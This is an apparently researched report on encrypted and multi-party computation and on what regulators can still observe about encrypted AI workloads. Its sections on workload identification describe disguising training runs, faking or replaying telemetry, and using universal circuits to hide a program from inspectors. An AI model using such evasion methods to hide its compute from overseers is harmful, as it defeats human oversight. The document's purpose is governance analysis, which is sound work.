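The garbler picks two random labels for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. An AND gate has four possible input combinations. The garbler encrypts the correct output label for each combination, using the two matching input labels as the key, and shuffles the four results. An evaluator who holds one label for each input wire can decrypt exactly one of the four. The evaluator gets an output label without learning whether it means 0 or 1, and uses it as part of the key for the next gate. At the end, the garbler reveals what the labels on the output wires mean.

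The evaluator needs the labels for its own inputs, but asking the garbler for them directly would reveal those inputs. The two parties therefore use oblivious transfer, in which the garbler offers both labels for a wire and the evaluator receives the one it wants. The garbler does not learn which label the evaluator received, and the evaluator learns nothing about the other label.

De Viti and colleagues find that logic circuits suit comparisons, while arithmetic on shares suits sums and matrix products. A transformer needs both kinds of operation, and some protocols switch between circuits and arithmetic partway through the computation.

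### Sharing the decryption key

Threshold FHE combines secret sharing with the homomorphic encryption described in the previous section. One operator still computes on ciphertexts, but several parties hold shares of the secret key, and no one can decrypt alone.

The toy ciphertext from the LWE example shows how this works. Its mask was (150, 207), its body was 204, and the key was (3, 5), all modulo 1024. Two parties can split the key into the shares (1000, 20) and (27, 1009), which add up to (3, 5). Each party multiplies the mask by its share. One gets 540 and the other 945, which add up to 1485, the amount a single key holder subtracts from the body.

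Each party adds a small random error to its partial decryption before publishing it, as *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) sets out. Without these errors, an observer who collected enough partial decryptions could solve for the key shares, as with LWE ciphertexts that have no errors. If the errors here are 3 and −1, the parties publish 543 and 944. Subtracting both from 204 gives 765 after wrapping around, and 765/256 still rounds to 3.

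In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites fit a statistical model in this way with CKKS. The coefficients agree with those from plaintext to within 1.73 × 10⁻¹². Every site has to contribute to each decryption, so if one refuses, nobody can read the result. Other designs let a smaller group decrypt. *BioZKFHE* (2026), a system for matching encrypted biometric data, splits the key among a committee so that any t members can decrypt, where the designers choose t.

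An overseer would also want to know how the key was generated. In *Tulva* (2026), a trusted dealer generates the whole key and then splits it, so one party holds all of it at least briefly. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) builds on full-threshold schemes in which each party draws its own key at random. The overall key is the sum of these keys, and no machine ever has to compute it.

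Some products sold as multi-party computation only protect keys. *Google Previews Multi-Party Compute Bank Custody System* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a system called Multi-Party Compute that splits the keys to banks' cryptocurrency holdings. Google previewed it in October 2026 and plans to launch it in 2027. A regulator who finds the term "multi-party computation" in a company's documents therefore cannot assume that the company is hiding a computation.

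### How many parties have to be honest

Lindell defines MPC security by comparing a protocol with an imaginary helper whom nobody can corrupt. The parties send their inputs to the helper, who computes the function and returns the results. A protocol is secure if an adversary who controls some of the parties can do no more harm in the protocol than it could with the helper.

Even then, two people who compute the average of their salaries can each work out what the other earns. A party can also enter a false number, which the helper would have accepted too.

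Protocols differ in what they expect corrupted parties to do. Semi-honest parties follow the instructions but study everything they receive, while malicious parties may send anything. In the worked example, C could add 1 to its share of the product before publishing it, and everyone would get 36 instead of 35. A protocol built for semi-honest parties has no defence against this. Protocols for malicious parties add checks, such as authentication codes on the shares, and stop if a check fails. Lindell also describes protocols for covert adversaries, which catch cheating only with a certain probability. These protocols suit parties who would lose more from being caught than they could gain by cheating.

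What a protocol can guarantee also depends on how many parties are corrupt. If fewer than half are, which is called an honest majority, suitable protocols can guarantee that the honest parties receive the result. With a dishonest majority, a protocol can still keep the inputs private as long as one party is honest, but a corrupt party may be able to take the result and withhold it from the others. De Viti and colleagues note that dishonest-majority protocols are usually more complex and need more communication. Two-party protocols always fall into the dishonest-majority category, because one corrupt party is already half.

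If more parties collude than a protocol allows for, its privacy guarantee fails. A, B and C together could recover the 7, the 5 and every intermediate value. With the straight-line version of Shamir's scheme, any two of them could. The checks against malicious behaviour do not prevent this, because the colluders can follow every instruction and compare their stored shares after the job finishes, which nobody watching the protocol would notice.

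### Taxes, wages and web browsers

In 2015 Estonian statisticians used MPC to find out whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time. Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues (2016) report in *Students and Taxes* that they linked 10,495,760 tax records with 623,361 education records, which tax secrecy law would normally have prevented. The tax board and the education ministry split every value into three additive shares before uploading it. Three hosts held the shares: a state IT authority, the finance ministry's IT centre, and Cybernetica, the company behind the software. The protocol was secure only against semi-honest hosts, so the hosts signed a contract promising not to collude.

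Preparing the data took about 384 hours of computation. A rehearsal with a larger invented dataset had taken 60 hours on a local network, where messages travelled faster. Mistakes wasted a lot of time because nobody could look at the data. The software treated an income with one missing component as entirely missing, so most students appeared to earn nothing, and the team lost about six days of computation. An analyst then ran the old script again by accident, and the team lost another eight days. A third error produced graphs that looked plausible, and the team found it too late to correct all of them.

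The Boston Women's Workforce Council used a simpler design to measure the city's pay gap. Each company added large random numbers to its pay totals. Boston University received the masked totals, and only the council could decrypt the random numbers. The university could therefore compute citywide figures without seeing any company's payroll, though it could have unmasked every company by colluding with the council. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that the 2017 analysis covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* reports that the state chose the university in 2025 to build a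 statewide version.

The largest of these systems, Divvi Up, collects usage statistics from Mozilla's Firefox browser and other applications. A user's device splits each measurement into two shares and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. The servers add up the shares from many users and reveal only totals, counts or histograms. Divvi Up had processed over 4.5 billion reports by July 2026, with peaks above 450 million a week, according to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026). Running one of the two servers is cheap, costing about $2,000 a month for 100 million reports a week, according to *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026).

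Divvi Up reached this scale by giving up generality. Jones and Geoghegan consider protocols that can compute any function far too inefficient for this volume of data. The Estonian software could run a much wider range of programs, but it took more than two weeks to prepare a dataset small enough for an ordinary laptop to handle. Neither result is much evidence about language models, whose speed under MPC depends on the protocol's overhead. These systems show that rival or independent organisations will run such servers for one another, although Jones and Geoghegan found recruiting a second organisation the hardest part.

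### What a single party can give an overseer

Every party normally has the circuit because it needs it to take part, so an overseer needs only one party's cooperation to learn what function they are computing. Estonia's finance ministry went further and had its IT centre review the source code, compile it and test it on invented records before any tax data left the tax board. The centre lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so it relied on published peer review for that.

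For a language model, the circuit would show the number and size of the layers. It would not have to show the weights, because a developer can enter them as a private input, just as users enter their prompts. The parties could also hide the program itself, as a customer can under FHE, and then even the circuit would reveal little about the job.

The data are much harder to get. If the parties use additive sharing, a single host's disk holds random numbers. The traffic an outsider could tap also consists of random numbers, usually encrypted as well, as it is between the Estonian servers. Jones and Geoghegan list subpoenas among the risks of collecting raw data on a central server. Under their design, a court that ordered one organisation to hand over its records would get one share of each measurement, which is useless without the other.

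A court with authority over enough of the parties could order them to produce their shares. All three Estonian hosts were in Estonia, so one country's courts could in principle have reached them all. If the hosts had been in three countries, an overseer would have needed help from three governments, and a single refusal would have blocked the request, because additive sharing requires every share to recover the data. None of the three deployments tested this. With a threshold scheme, a single refusal may not block the request, because an overseer needs only enough parties to reach the threshold, whichever countries they are in. The same applies to the key shares in threshold FHE.

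The owners of the inputs still have their own plaintext. Estonia's tax board kept its tax records and the education ministry kept its student records, and an investigator could have asked for both. But the linked database, which matched each student's degree to their income, never existed in readable form. Estonia's data protection authority concluded that the study did not process personal data and so did not need its permission. Companies that run AI systems under MPC could make a similar argument to their regulators.

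The Estonian hosts agreed on a deletion date in advance and erased their shares when the analysis ended on 1 July 2015. With additive sharing, the remaining shares are useless once one host deletes its own, so an order that reaches the parties after that can't recover the data from them.

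## What can an inspector still learn about an encrypted computation?

Suppose a regulator sends an inspector to examine the eight rented accelerators that run a language model on encrypted documents. The inspector may copy every disk, record all network traffic and attach instruments to the chips, but does not have the company's secret key. If the encryption is sound, the inspector can learn nothing about the documents except their approximate length. The inspector can still learn a lot about the job, usually including which program is running.

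### Two documents the inspector cannot tell apart

Suppose the company runs one of two documents of equal length through the model, either a supply contract or a plan for an attack. The inspector has a test that examines everything on the machines and correctly identifies the document 60% of the time.

The machines start with the circuit, the public keys (including the evaluation keys) and the encrypted document, and compute everything else from them without any secret input. Anyone else who had these inputs could reproduce the whole run.

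An adversary could therefore use the test to win the game that defines semantic security. The adversary submits the contract and the plan as the two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. It runs the circuit on that ciphertext, applies the inspector's test to the record of the run, and gives the test's answer as its guess. The guess is right 60% of the time, so ε is 0.1, which is far too large for a secure scheme. If the scheme is semantically secure, no efficient test of this kind exists.

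A long document may fill 100 ciphertexts, while the game involves only one, so the argument changes the contract into the plan one ciphertext at a time. If the test is right 60% of the time on either document, it answers "plan" for 60% of plans and 40% of contracts. That difference of 20 percentage points is spread over 100 replacements, so at least one replacement must change the rate of "plan" answers by 0.2 points or more. An adversary could use that single ciphertext to win the game with an ε of at least 0.001, which is still too large.

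The argument also covers physical measurements. The adversary could run the circuit on the same model of chip and record its power draw, so a power reading cannot help the inspector tell the documents apart either. Unencrypted jobs have no such protection. *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) describes a device that measures power at a computer's HDMI and USB ports. Its designers could use the measurements to infer which video clip the graphics chip was rendering. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that other researchers have reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a language model handled each token.

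### What the argument assumes

The two runs look the same to the inspector only if the inspector has neither the key nor any decrypted results, both runs use the same circuit, and the two inputs fill the same number of ciphertexts. If the company summarised the contract with one model and worked on the plan with another, the inspector could tell the runs apart by which model each one used.

The evaluation keys must not leak anything either. Semantic security alone does not guarantee this, because its definition covers only messages that an adversary can choose without knowing the secret key, and evaluation keys contain encryptions of that key.

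The argument does not cover the customer's behaviour. Suppose a bank checks every payment under FHE and orders a second, longer check whenever the decrypted result looks suspicious. The operator cannot read either result, but it learns from the bank's orders which payments looked suspicious. It can also see what time of day the bank sends queries and how many it sends.

The argument for MPC is similar. A party with too few shares to recover the data could have generated everything it received using only its own input and output, so its records reveal nothing beyond that input and output.

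### The operator usually knows the program

FHE alone does not hide the program, because semantic security protects only encrypted messages and the operator needs a readable circuit to follow.

In *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025) ran parts of three language models under CKKS. Their server holds the weight matrices in plaintext and multiplies the user's encrypted numbers by them. An inspector with access to such a server could copy the weights and compare them with those of published models. If none matched, the inspector could run the copied model on their own questions to see what it can do.

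An inspector who could not read the weights might still recognise the model's structure from the operations. The first feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 by 14,336 entries. Garimella and colleagues needed 272 rotations of packed ciphertexts to multiply by it with one method and 24,579 with another. Each rotation distance also requires its own evaluation key. The number of rotations and the list of keys therefore depend on the matrix sizes and the method, and an inspector could compare both with those of known programs.

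A customer with a private model can encrypt the weights as well. The operator then multiplies ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which is slower, and can see that the model is a transformer and how many layers it has and their size. The operator cannot tell a chatbot from a model trained on virus genomes if the two have the same structure.

### Turning the program into data

A universal circuit can hide the structure too. It is a fixed circuit that takes two inputs, a description p of a program and the data x, and computes whatever the described program would compute from x. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits*, write this as

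UC(p, x) = C(x)

for every circuit C up to a chosen size n. They compare it to a processor carrying out a list of instructions.

The circuit consists partly of universal gates, which can act as any gate with two inputs. One way to build such a gate uses four control bits. For inputs a and b, it computes

c₀₀(1 − a)(1 − b) + c₀₁(1 − a)b + c₁₀a(1 − b) + c₁₁ab

Exactly one of the four products of a and b equals 1, so the gate outputs the control bit next to that product. With the control bits 0, 0, 0, 1, the gate is an AND gate, and with 0, 1, 1, 0, it outputs 1 only when a and b differ.

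The wiring also has to be programmable, so the circuit has switches between its gates. A switch with inputs u and v and control bit s outputs u + s(v − u) and v + s(u − v), so it passes the two values through unchanged if s is 0 and swaps them if s is 1. By setting the control bits, the customer can route any value to the gate that uses it.

If the customer encrypts the control bits, the operator performs the same additions and multiplications for every program up to size n. Two such programs are then two inputs to the same circuit, so the argument about the contract and the plan applies to them. The operator learns only the number of inputs and outputs and, as Alhassan, Günther and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient and Scalable Universal Circuits*, an upper limit on the program's size.

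Leslie Valiant published the basic construction of a universal circuit in 1976. It splits the wiring problem for n gates into two problems of half the size, adds a number of switches proportional to n, and repeats this about log₂ n times, so the total is on the order of n log n. No design can avoid this growth, because specifying which of n gates a wire comes from takes about log₂ n bits, and the universal circuit must receive all those bits as input.

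Valiant's two versions need about 5n log n and 4.75n log n AND gates, and about four times as many gates in total. Liu and colleagues reduced the number of AND gates to 3n log n and proved that their approach can't go below 2.95n log n. AND gates matter most because each one requires multiplying encrypted values.

| Program | Size of the ordinary circuit | AND gates in the universal circuit | Ratio |
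|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two 32-bit numbers | 342 | 6,930 | 20 |
| AES encryption of one block | 38,518 | 1.58 million | 41 |
| SHA-256, a hash function | 201,206 | 9.65 million | 48 |

The ratio keeps rising slowly. For a circuit with a trillion gates, 3 log₂ n is about 120.

Depth is a worse problem for FHE. Valiant's circuits have a depth on the order of n even when the original program is shallow, so a program with a million gates in twenty layers could become a chain hundreds of thousands of steps long. Long chains require frequent bootstrapping under FHE and many rounds of messages in some MPC protocols. Alhassan and colleagues mention another construction that keeps the depth proportional to the original, but its size grows with n³, so a million gates would become roughly 10¹⁸.

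Universal circuits also work on single bits, whereas CKKS processes tens of thousands of numbers with one operation. A customer who hid a language model with a universal circuit would lose that advantage.

This is why hidden programs are rare. Liu and colleagues write that researchers long saw Valiant's circuit more as a proof of feasibility than as a practical tool. Kolesnikov and Schneider built the first implementation and suggested uses such as airport no-fly checks and credit scoring, where the party supplying the data must not learn the rule. These programs are small and typically run under MPC. Commercial AI also has little demand for hidden programs, because the company running the model often owns it, and then only the user has something to hide from that company.

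In a variant with lower overhead, both parties know a list of possible programs, and only the choice of program is hidden. An inspector who has the list can therefore know that the program is on it, but not which one it is.

### What remains visible

Encryption leaves the following signals for an inspector who has the operator's cooperation.

| Signal | What it can show | How encryption affects it |
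|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity and payments | Who ordered the job and how much they spent | No effect |
| Number of chips and running time | An upper limit on the amount of computation | One plaintext operation takes many encrypted ones |
| Electricity use | How hard the chips worked | Same as above |
| Network traffic | Number and timing of queries, and which organisations take part in an MPC job | Messages are much larger, and their size no longer follows the content |
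| Ciphertext size | Scheme settings and the number of multiplications left | Exists only in encrypted jobs |
| Evaluation keys | Scheme settings and the rotations the program uses | Exist only in encrypted jobs |

Ciphertext sizes are easy to calculate. Garimella and colleagues give typical CKKS settings of 65,536 coefficients per polynomial and a modulus of about 1,500 bits. A ciphertext has two polynomials, so it takes up 2 × 65,536 × 1,500 bits, or about 25 megabytes. It can hold up to 32,768 numbers and is the same size even if it holds only one.

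GPT-2, a small model from 2019, represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, so the four-token phrase "fully homomorphic encryption" needs 3,072 slots. A 42-token prompt needs 32,256 and could still fit into one ciphertext. If the customer always sends one full-sized ciphertext and the operator always runs the circuit for 42 tokens, the inspector cannot tell the two prompts apart. If the operator uses a smaller circuit for shorter prompts, the inspector can estimate a prompt's length from the running time. In Garimella and colleagues' tests, multiplying two encrypted 16 × 16 matrices took 14.5 seconds at the lowest setting, and multiplying two 64 × 64 matrices took 67.2 seconds.

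Ciphertexts also shrink during a job, because each rescaling after a multiplication removes part of the modulus. An inspector can therefore tell from a ciphertext's size how many more multiplications it can go through before bootstrapping. With a complete record of these sizes, they could work out how often the program bootstraps and how deep each stretch between bootstraps is.

### How encrypted arithmetic looks to the hardware

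FHE uses a processor differently from ordinary AI. Neural networks mostly multiply short floating-point numbers, while FHE multiplies large whole numbers modulo q and does almost no floating-point arithmetic. Processors cannot handle a 1,500-bit number in one step, so FHE software splits it into about two dozen or more remainders that each fit in a 64-bit word.

The number-theoretic transform (NTT), a relative of the Fourier transform for whole numbers, is another characteristic operation, and an encrypted job performs it constantly. It converts a polynomial's coefficients into its values at suitable points, so the machine can multiply two polynomials by multiplying their values at each point. Multiplying two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients directly would take over four billion small multiplications, while a transform of that length takes about half a million.

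FHE also moves a lot of data for each calculation. Garimella and colleagues ran encrypted additions, multiplications and rotations on a server processor, counted the 64-bit integer operations, and measured the traffic to main memory. They found that the processor did about 0.1 operations per byte moved, so it spent much of its time waiting for data. By comparison, multiplying two unencrypted 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of two-byte numbers takes over 1,300 operations per byte if each number moves between memory and the processor only once.

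Ciphertexts are large even for simple data. Cousins, Polyakov and colleagues (2023), in *TREBUCHET*, give the example of a four-byte integer that grows to more than 20 kilobytes when encrypted. Their project designs a chip for FHE with native 128-bit modular arithmetic, which most ordinary chips lack. An inspector who found racks of such chips in a data centre could tell what they were for without taking any measurements.

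On ordinary chips, an inspector should not rely on one number such as operations per byte. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether this ratio could identify AI training on an Nvidia H100. Of 286 configurations that were not training, 101 fell within the range of training. They also found that a language model writing text token by token is limited by memory, as FHE is. Low arithmetic per byte is therefore weak evidence of encryption unless the chip is also doing large amounts of integer arithmetic and NTTs. The figure of 0.1 comes from a conventional processor with its vector instructions switched off, and may differ on an AI accelerator.

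Recognising FHE would also reveal little about the computation it protects. The same transforms and memory traffic occur whether the job is a fraud detector or a chatbot. To tell them apart, the inspector has to look at the order and number of operations, or at the program itself.

### Experiments on recognising workloads

Two experiments from 2026 show how well outside signals identify unencrypted jobs. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once per second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Of these, 867 were AI training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

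Their classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. Given 30-second stretches of readings, it was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a chip was training a model. It wrongly detected training in about 3% of the stretches that contained none.

They then disguised training runs in 20 different ways and tested the classifier on each type of disguise without having trained it on that type. It detected 92.2% of the disguised runs on average. The lowest rate was 42.6%, for an evader who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and trained only a small add-on to a model, in between long stretches of inference. Detection rates were at least 99.6% when the disguised training was spread over several chips.

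These results hold only if the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the machine's software could send false readings or replay readings from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

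Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's weights. The researchers expect the update's speed to depend on memory rather than arithmetic, and it causes a short dip in power draw. When they disguised the training, the classifier still recognised at least 99% of recordings for three of four unfamiliar disguises. For the fourth, it recognised between 48% and 88%, but a special rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% in the four models with reported figures.

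Such a probe requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. The experiment also covered only one chip, and its inference runs included prompt processing but not text generation, which a chatbot also does.

Neither experiment included an FHE job, so the reported accuracy figures do not apply to encrypted computation. The closest workloads to FHE among Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 were Fourier transforms, integer matrix multiplication and memory copying. Their classifier also has only three labels, so it would have to classify an encrypted chatbot as training, inference or non-AI work.

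A classifier trained on examples of FHE could probably recognise it, since its arithmetic is so unusual. It's harder to say whether the classifier could distinguish encrypted training from encrypted inference. In ordinary training, the optimiser update stands out because it is more limited by memory than the steps around it. In an encrypted job, nearly every step is limited by memory, so the update could stand out much less or not at all.

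However, the cryptography does not rule out such a test, because the indistinguishability argument only covers different inputs to the same circuit, and training and inference are different circuits. The fixed order of operations in an encrypted program also gives a classifier a regular pattern to learn. Researchers could check whether the test works by recording the power draw of encrypted training and inference on the same chip. The test would fail if both programs ran on a universal circuit, because they would produce the same pattern.

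### What readable code and data would have shown

Even with full access to plaintext, an inspector would often be unsure of a job's purpose. Suppose the eight accelerators ran without encryption, and the prompts asked the model to find weaknesses in a hospital's network and write code to exploit them. A criminal and a security firm hired by the hospital would send the same prompts. Only the firm would have a contract with the hospital, and the inspector would not find that contract on the chips.

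Training has the same problem. A company that trains a model on thousands of samples of malicious software may be building a virus scanner or a tool that writes viruses. The code and data can be identical in both cases, particularly at an early stage.

Testing the finished model would help only up to a point. Reuel and colleagues note that a model may show no dangerous ability in a test because it lacks the ability or because the test was inadequate. They estimate that GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, more than the number of particles in the observable universe, so an inspector cannot try them all. They add that whether an answer is harmful may depend on the context.

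In the hospital case, encryption would still keep the inspector from reading the prompts. The prompts would have shown that someone was planning to break into a particular network, which would have given the inspector a reason to call the hospital.

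## How likely is the encryption to be broken?

An inspector who cannot get the key to the hospital prompts might try to break the encryption. As of December 2026, nobody has published a practical attack on properly configured FHE. But on 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the family of mathematical problems that most practical FHE relies on for its security. This weakens the case for trusting FHE in the long run. Mishandled keys and decrypted results are a more immediate risk.

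### What practical FHE assumes

Most practical FHE is safe only if an attacker cannot find a Ring-LWE key from the masks and bodies. Nobody has proved that finding the key is hard. Cryptographers have proved that anyone who can solve Ring-LWE can also solve certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. This proof supports the security of FHE only if those lattice problems are hard.

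Designers choose the number of coefficients n and the modulus q by estimating how much computation the best known attack would need. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, 2024) treats Ring-LWE as plain LWE in these estimates, because nobody knew how to exploit the polynomial structure.

Cryptanalysts had already learned to exploit structure in NTRU, a related lattice problem that some FHE schemes used with a large modulus q. The attacks apply when q exceeds roughly n^2.484, where n is the ring dimension, and they left some of these schemes insecure. For n = 32,768 that limit is about 37 bits, while deep FHE computations use a modulus of several hundred bits or more.

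Bootstrapping often requires further assumptions. Many CKKS implementations use sparse keys, in which most coefficients are zero, because they reduce the computation bootstrapping needs. Sparse keys also make the encryption easier to attack. Bossuat and colleagues left sparse keys out of their tables because their estimation tool did not cover attacks that exploit sparsity.

Bootstrapping with a single key also assumes circular security, meaning that it is safe to publish an encryption of the key under itself. *Learning with Errors, Circular Security, and Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes an artificial scheme that is semantically secure until somebody encrypts the secret key under itself, because it outputs that one message unchanged. Real schemes have no such obvious flaw, but fifteen years after Gentry's first scheme, nobody could prove the circular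 security of the LWE schemes that followed. The paper shows that several of them are secure if one new conjecture holds, which gives cryptanalysts a specific claim to attack. Its results do not directly cover Ring-LWE.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

An internal Claude model found the algorithm that Anthropic published in November. It applies to module lattices, where the secret key consists of k polynomials with n coefficients each. Cryptographers call k the rank, and Ring-LWE has rank one. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), some of whose members saw the results two weeks early, gives the running time in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as

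n^(poly(k) · log n)

where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), a type of growth called quasi-polynomial. The table compares it with two faster types of growth, with every unknown constant set to 1.

| n | Exponential: 2ⁿ | Slightly subexponential: 2^(n/ln ln n) | Quasi-polynomial: n^(log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^149 | 2^64 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^529 | 2^100 |
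| 32,768 | 2^32,768 | about 2^14,000 | 2^225 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | about 2^27,200 | 2^256 |

The table's figures greatly understate the computation an attack would need, because they leave out very large constants. CIRG estimated the number of quantum operations needed to attack the smallest versions of two standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Both have n = 256, for which the table gives 2^64, but CIRG's estimate is far above 2^1000, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. Older attacks on these standards need vastly less computation than that, but still far more than anyone can perform.

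Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which underlie plain LWE. CIRG concludes that other results in the release strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

Experts disagree about how much the result matters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, writing just before the paper came out, concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE no longer counts as hard for quantum computers. He granted that the constants make the attack impractical, but added that researchers often improve constants. *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that experts who spoke to NPR think the attack may never be usable. CIRG expects improvements soon but does not know whether they will make real systems easier to break.

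Earlier claims of this kind failed quickly. In April 2024 Yilei Chen published a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE, but about a week later he acknowledged an error that he could not fix. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes another claim, which three researchers refuted by 15 August by showing that no change to the analysis could make the algorithm work. CIRG reported no such flaw in Anthropic's algorithm, and optimised the attack to estimate the resources it would need.

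### Why FHE is more exposed than the NIST standards

The NIST standards reach higher security levels by raising the rank while keeping the ring degree, n, at 256. The new algorithm's advantage appears as n grows, so CIRG considers it mainly a warning about systems that scale up by raising n. Most FHE schemes do this, keeping the rank at one and raising n to tens of thousands. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack requires rings of extremely large degree, and contrasts this with standards that use degrees of 256 to 1,024.

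There seems to be no published estimate of how many operations the algorithm would need at FHE parameters, so its effect on FHE has to be inferred from the formula. The attack still needs more operations as n grows. Between n = 256 and n = 65,536, log n doubles, so the exponent becomes four times as large at the same rank. But FHE does not have a correspondingly large safety margin against older attacks, because its huge modulus makes them easier. Designers raise n mainly to compensate, usually aiming for an attack to need about 2^128 operations. The new algorithm would therefore matter only if it needed fewer operations than that, and nobody has shown that it does for any FHE scheme.

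The formula does show that designers would gain less from raising n, their usual response to a better attack. Going from 32,768 to 65,536 coefficients doubles the exponent of an exponential attack but raises the exponent of a quasi-polynomial one by only 14%, from 225 to 256 in the table.

Some FHE schemes may be more vulnerable than others. When Chen published his algorithm, Smart (2024) concluded in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that it would have applied to BGV but would have needed considerable improvement to apply to TFHE. *The Paper*, a discussion on the OpenFHE library's forum, groups CKKS with BGV because of its ratio between n and q. According to Ryan, the modulus is also one of the factors that strongly affect Anthropic's attack, but nobody has published a comparison of FHE schemes under that attack.

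Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. That would be much harder for FHE than for web browsers, because FHE would lose the polynomial form, which reduces the space needed by a factor of about 16,000 at n = 32,768. An encrypted language model that already strains eight accelerators could hardly run if it needed that much more space.

### Slightly faster attacks on ordinary computers

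The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. Since the search for a secret key can be rewritten as such a puzzle, cryptographers soon derived new attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers.

Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, works one out in a text that names ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from him. It covers keys made of zeros and ones, with errors spread evenly over a known range, and later extends the method to other cases. The running time is

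2^O(N/√log N)

where N is the number of coefficients times the number of binary digits the attack has to track for each.

With n = 32,768 and errors that take 40 possible values, the attack tracks 8 digits, so N is 2^18. If the hidden constant were 1, the attack would take about 2^61,800 steps, while trying every key takes 2^32,768. On that assumption, the attack would be faster than trying every key only when n exceeds about 2^61. The derivation doesn't give a size at which the attack becomes worthwhile, because the solver it uses gains an advantage only at astronomical sizes.

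*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a similar attack on plain LWE that does not use the refutation. It takes 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps, the growth shown in the table's middle column, and does not directly apply to structured lattices. An overseer could not use either attack, but both show that theorists are still finding better methods for problems they have studied for two decades.

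### Decrypted results that reveal the key

Cryptographic systems often fail without anyone solving the hard mathematical problem they rely on. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search for flaws in published constructions and then reviewed the findings themselves. Eight constructions failed, including a voting protocol that failed to let a coerced voter hide their vote. In every case, the flaw was in how the designers had used the hard problem.

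CKKS has a weakness of this type, which Li and Micciancio described in 2021. It arises when a customer shares a decrypted result with someone who has the ciphertext. In the toy example from the explanation of LWE, the first ciphertext had the mask (100, 200) and the body 534. Subtracting the mask times the key from the body gave 258, which is the scaled message 256 plus an error of 2. An exact scheme rounds this to 1 and discards the error. CKKS leaves the error in the result, so a customer who shares the full result reveals 258.

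Anyone with the ciphertext can now subtract 258 from 534 and learn that

100s₁ + 200s₂ = 276 (mod 1024)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two numbers in the key. The second ciphertext gives 50s₁ + 7s₂ = 185 in the same way. These equations contain no errors, so ordinary algebra solves them. There are four solutions, and only (3, 5), the actual key, consists of small numbers. With Ring-LWE, a single shared result is usually enough, because its mask is a polynomial that supplies as many equations as the key has coefficients.

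Customers can prevent this by adding a much larger random error to a result before they share it, although this makes the result somewhat less precise. The added error must be large enough for the worst case. In 2024 Guo and colleagues still recovered keys where developers had matched it to the typical error in the ciphertext. Two other groups, Cheon and colleagues and Checri and colleagues, extended the attack to exact schemes that year. In those schemes a wrong answer shows that the error has crossed the rounding limit, and an attacker can recover the key from enough of these clues.

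A regulator could obtain a key this way by accident. Suppose it has copied the operator's ciphertexts and asks a bank for the exact decrypted risk scores as evidence. If the bank sends the scores without adding errors to them, the regulator may be able to work out the key and read everything else encrypted under it. A chatbot user who forwards a reply runs much less risk, because the words in the reply reveal little about the exact numbers used to choose them.

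Spot checks could also expose the key if an inspector or operator chose which ciphertexts the customer had to decrypt. Bossuat and colleagues point out that a customer who decrypts the encrypted key material in the evaluation keys and reports the result reveals the key. A list of forbidden ciphertexts would not prevent this, because adding an encryption of zero makes a ciphertext look different without changing its content.

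### Keys in the wrong hands

Someone who has the key can read encrypted data without breaking the encryption. All users of the Bel-0 demonstration share one key, and according to Belfort's *Current limitations*, the company has published the seed it used to generate that key. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the demonstration can therefore decrypt it, so an inspector would not need Belfort's help. The company recommends the preview for test data only.

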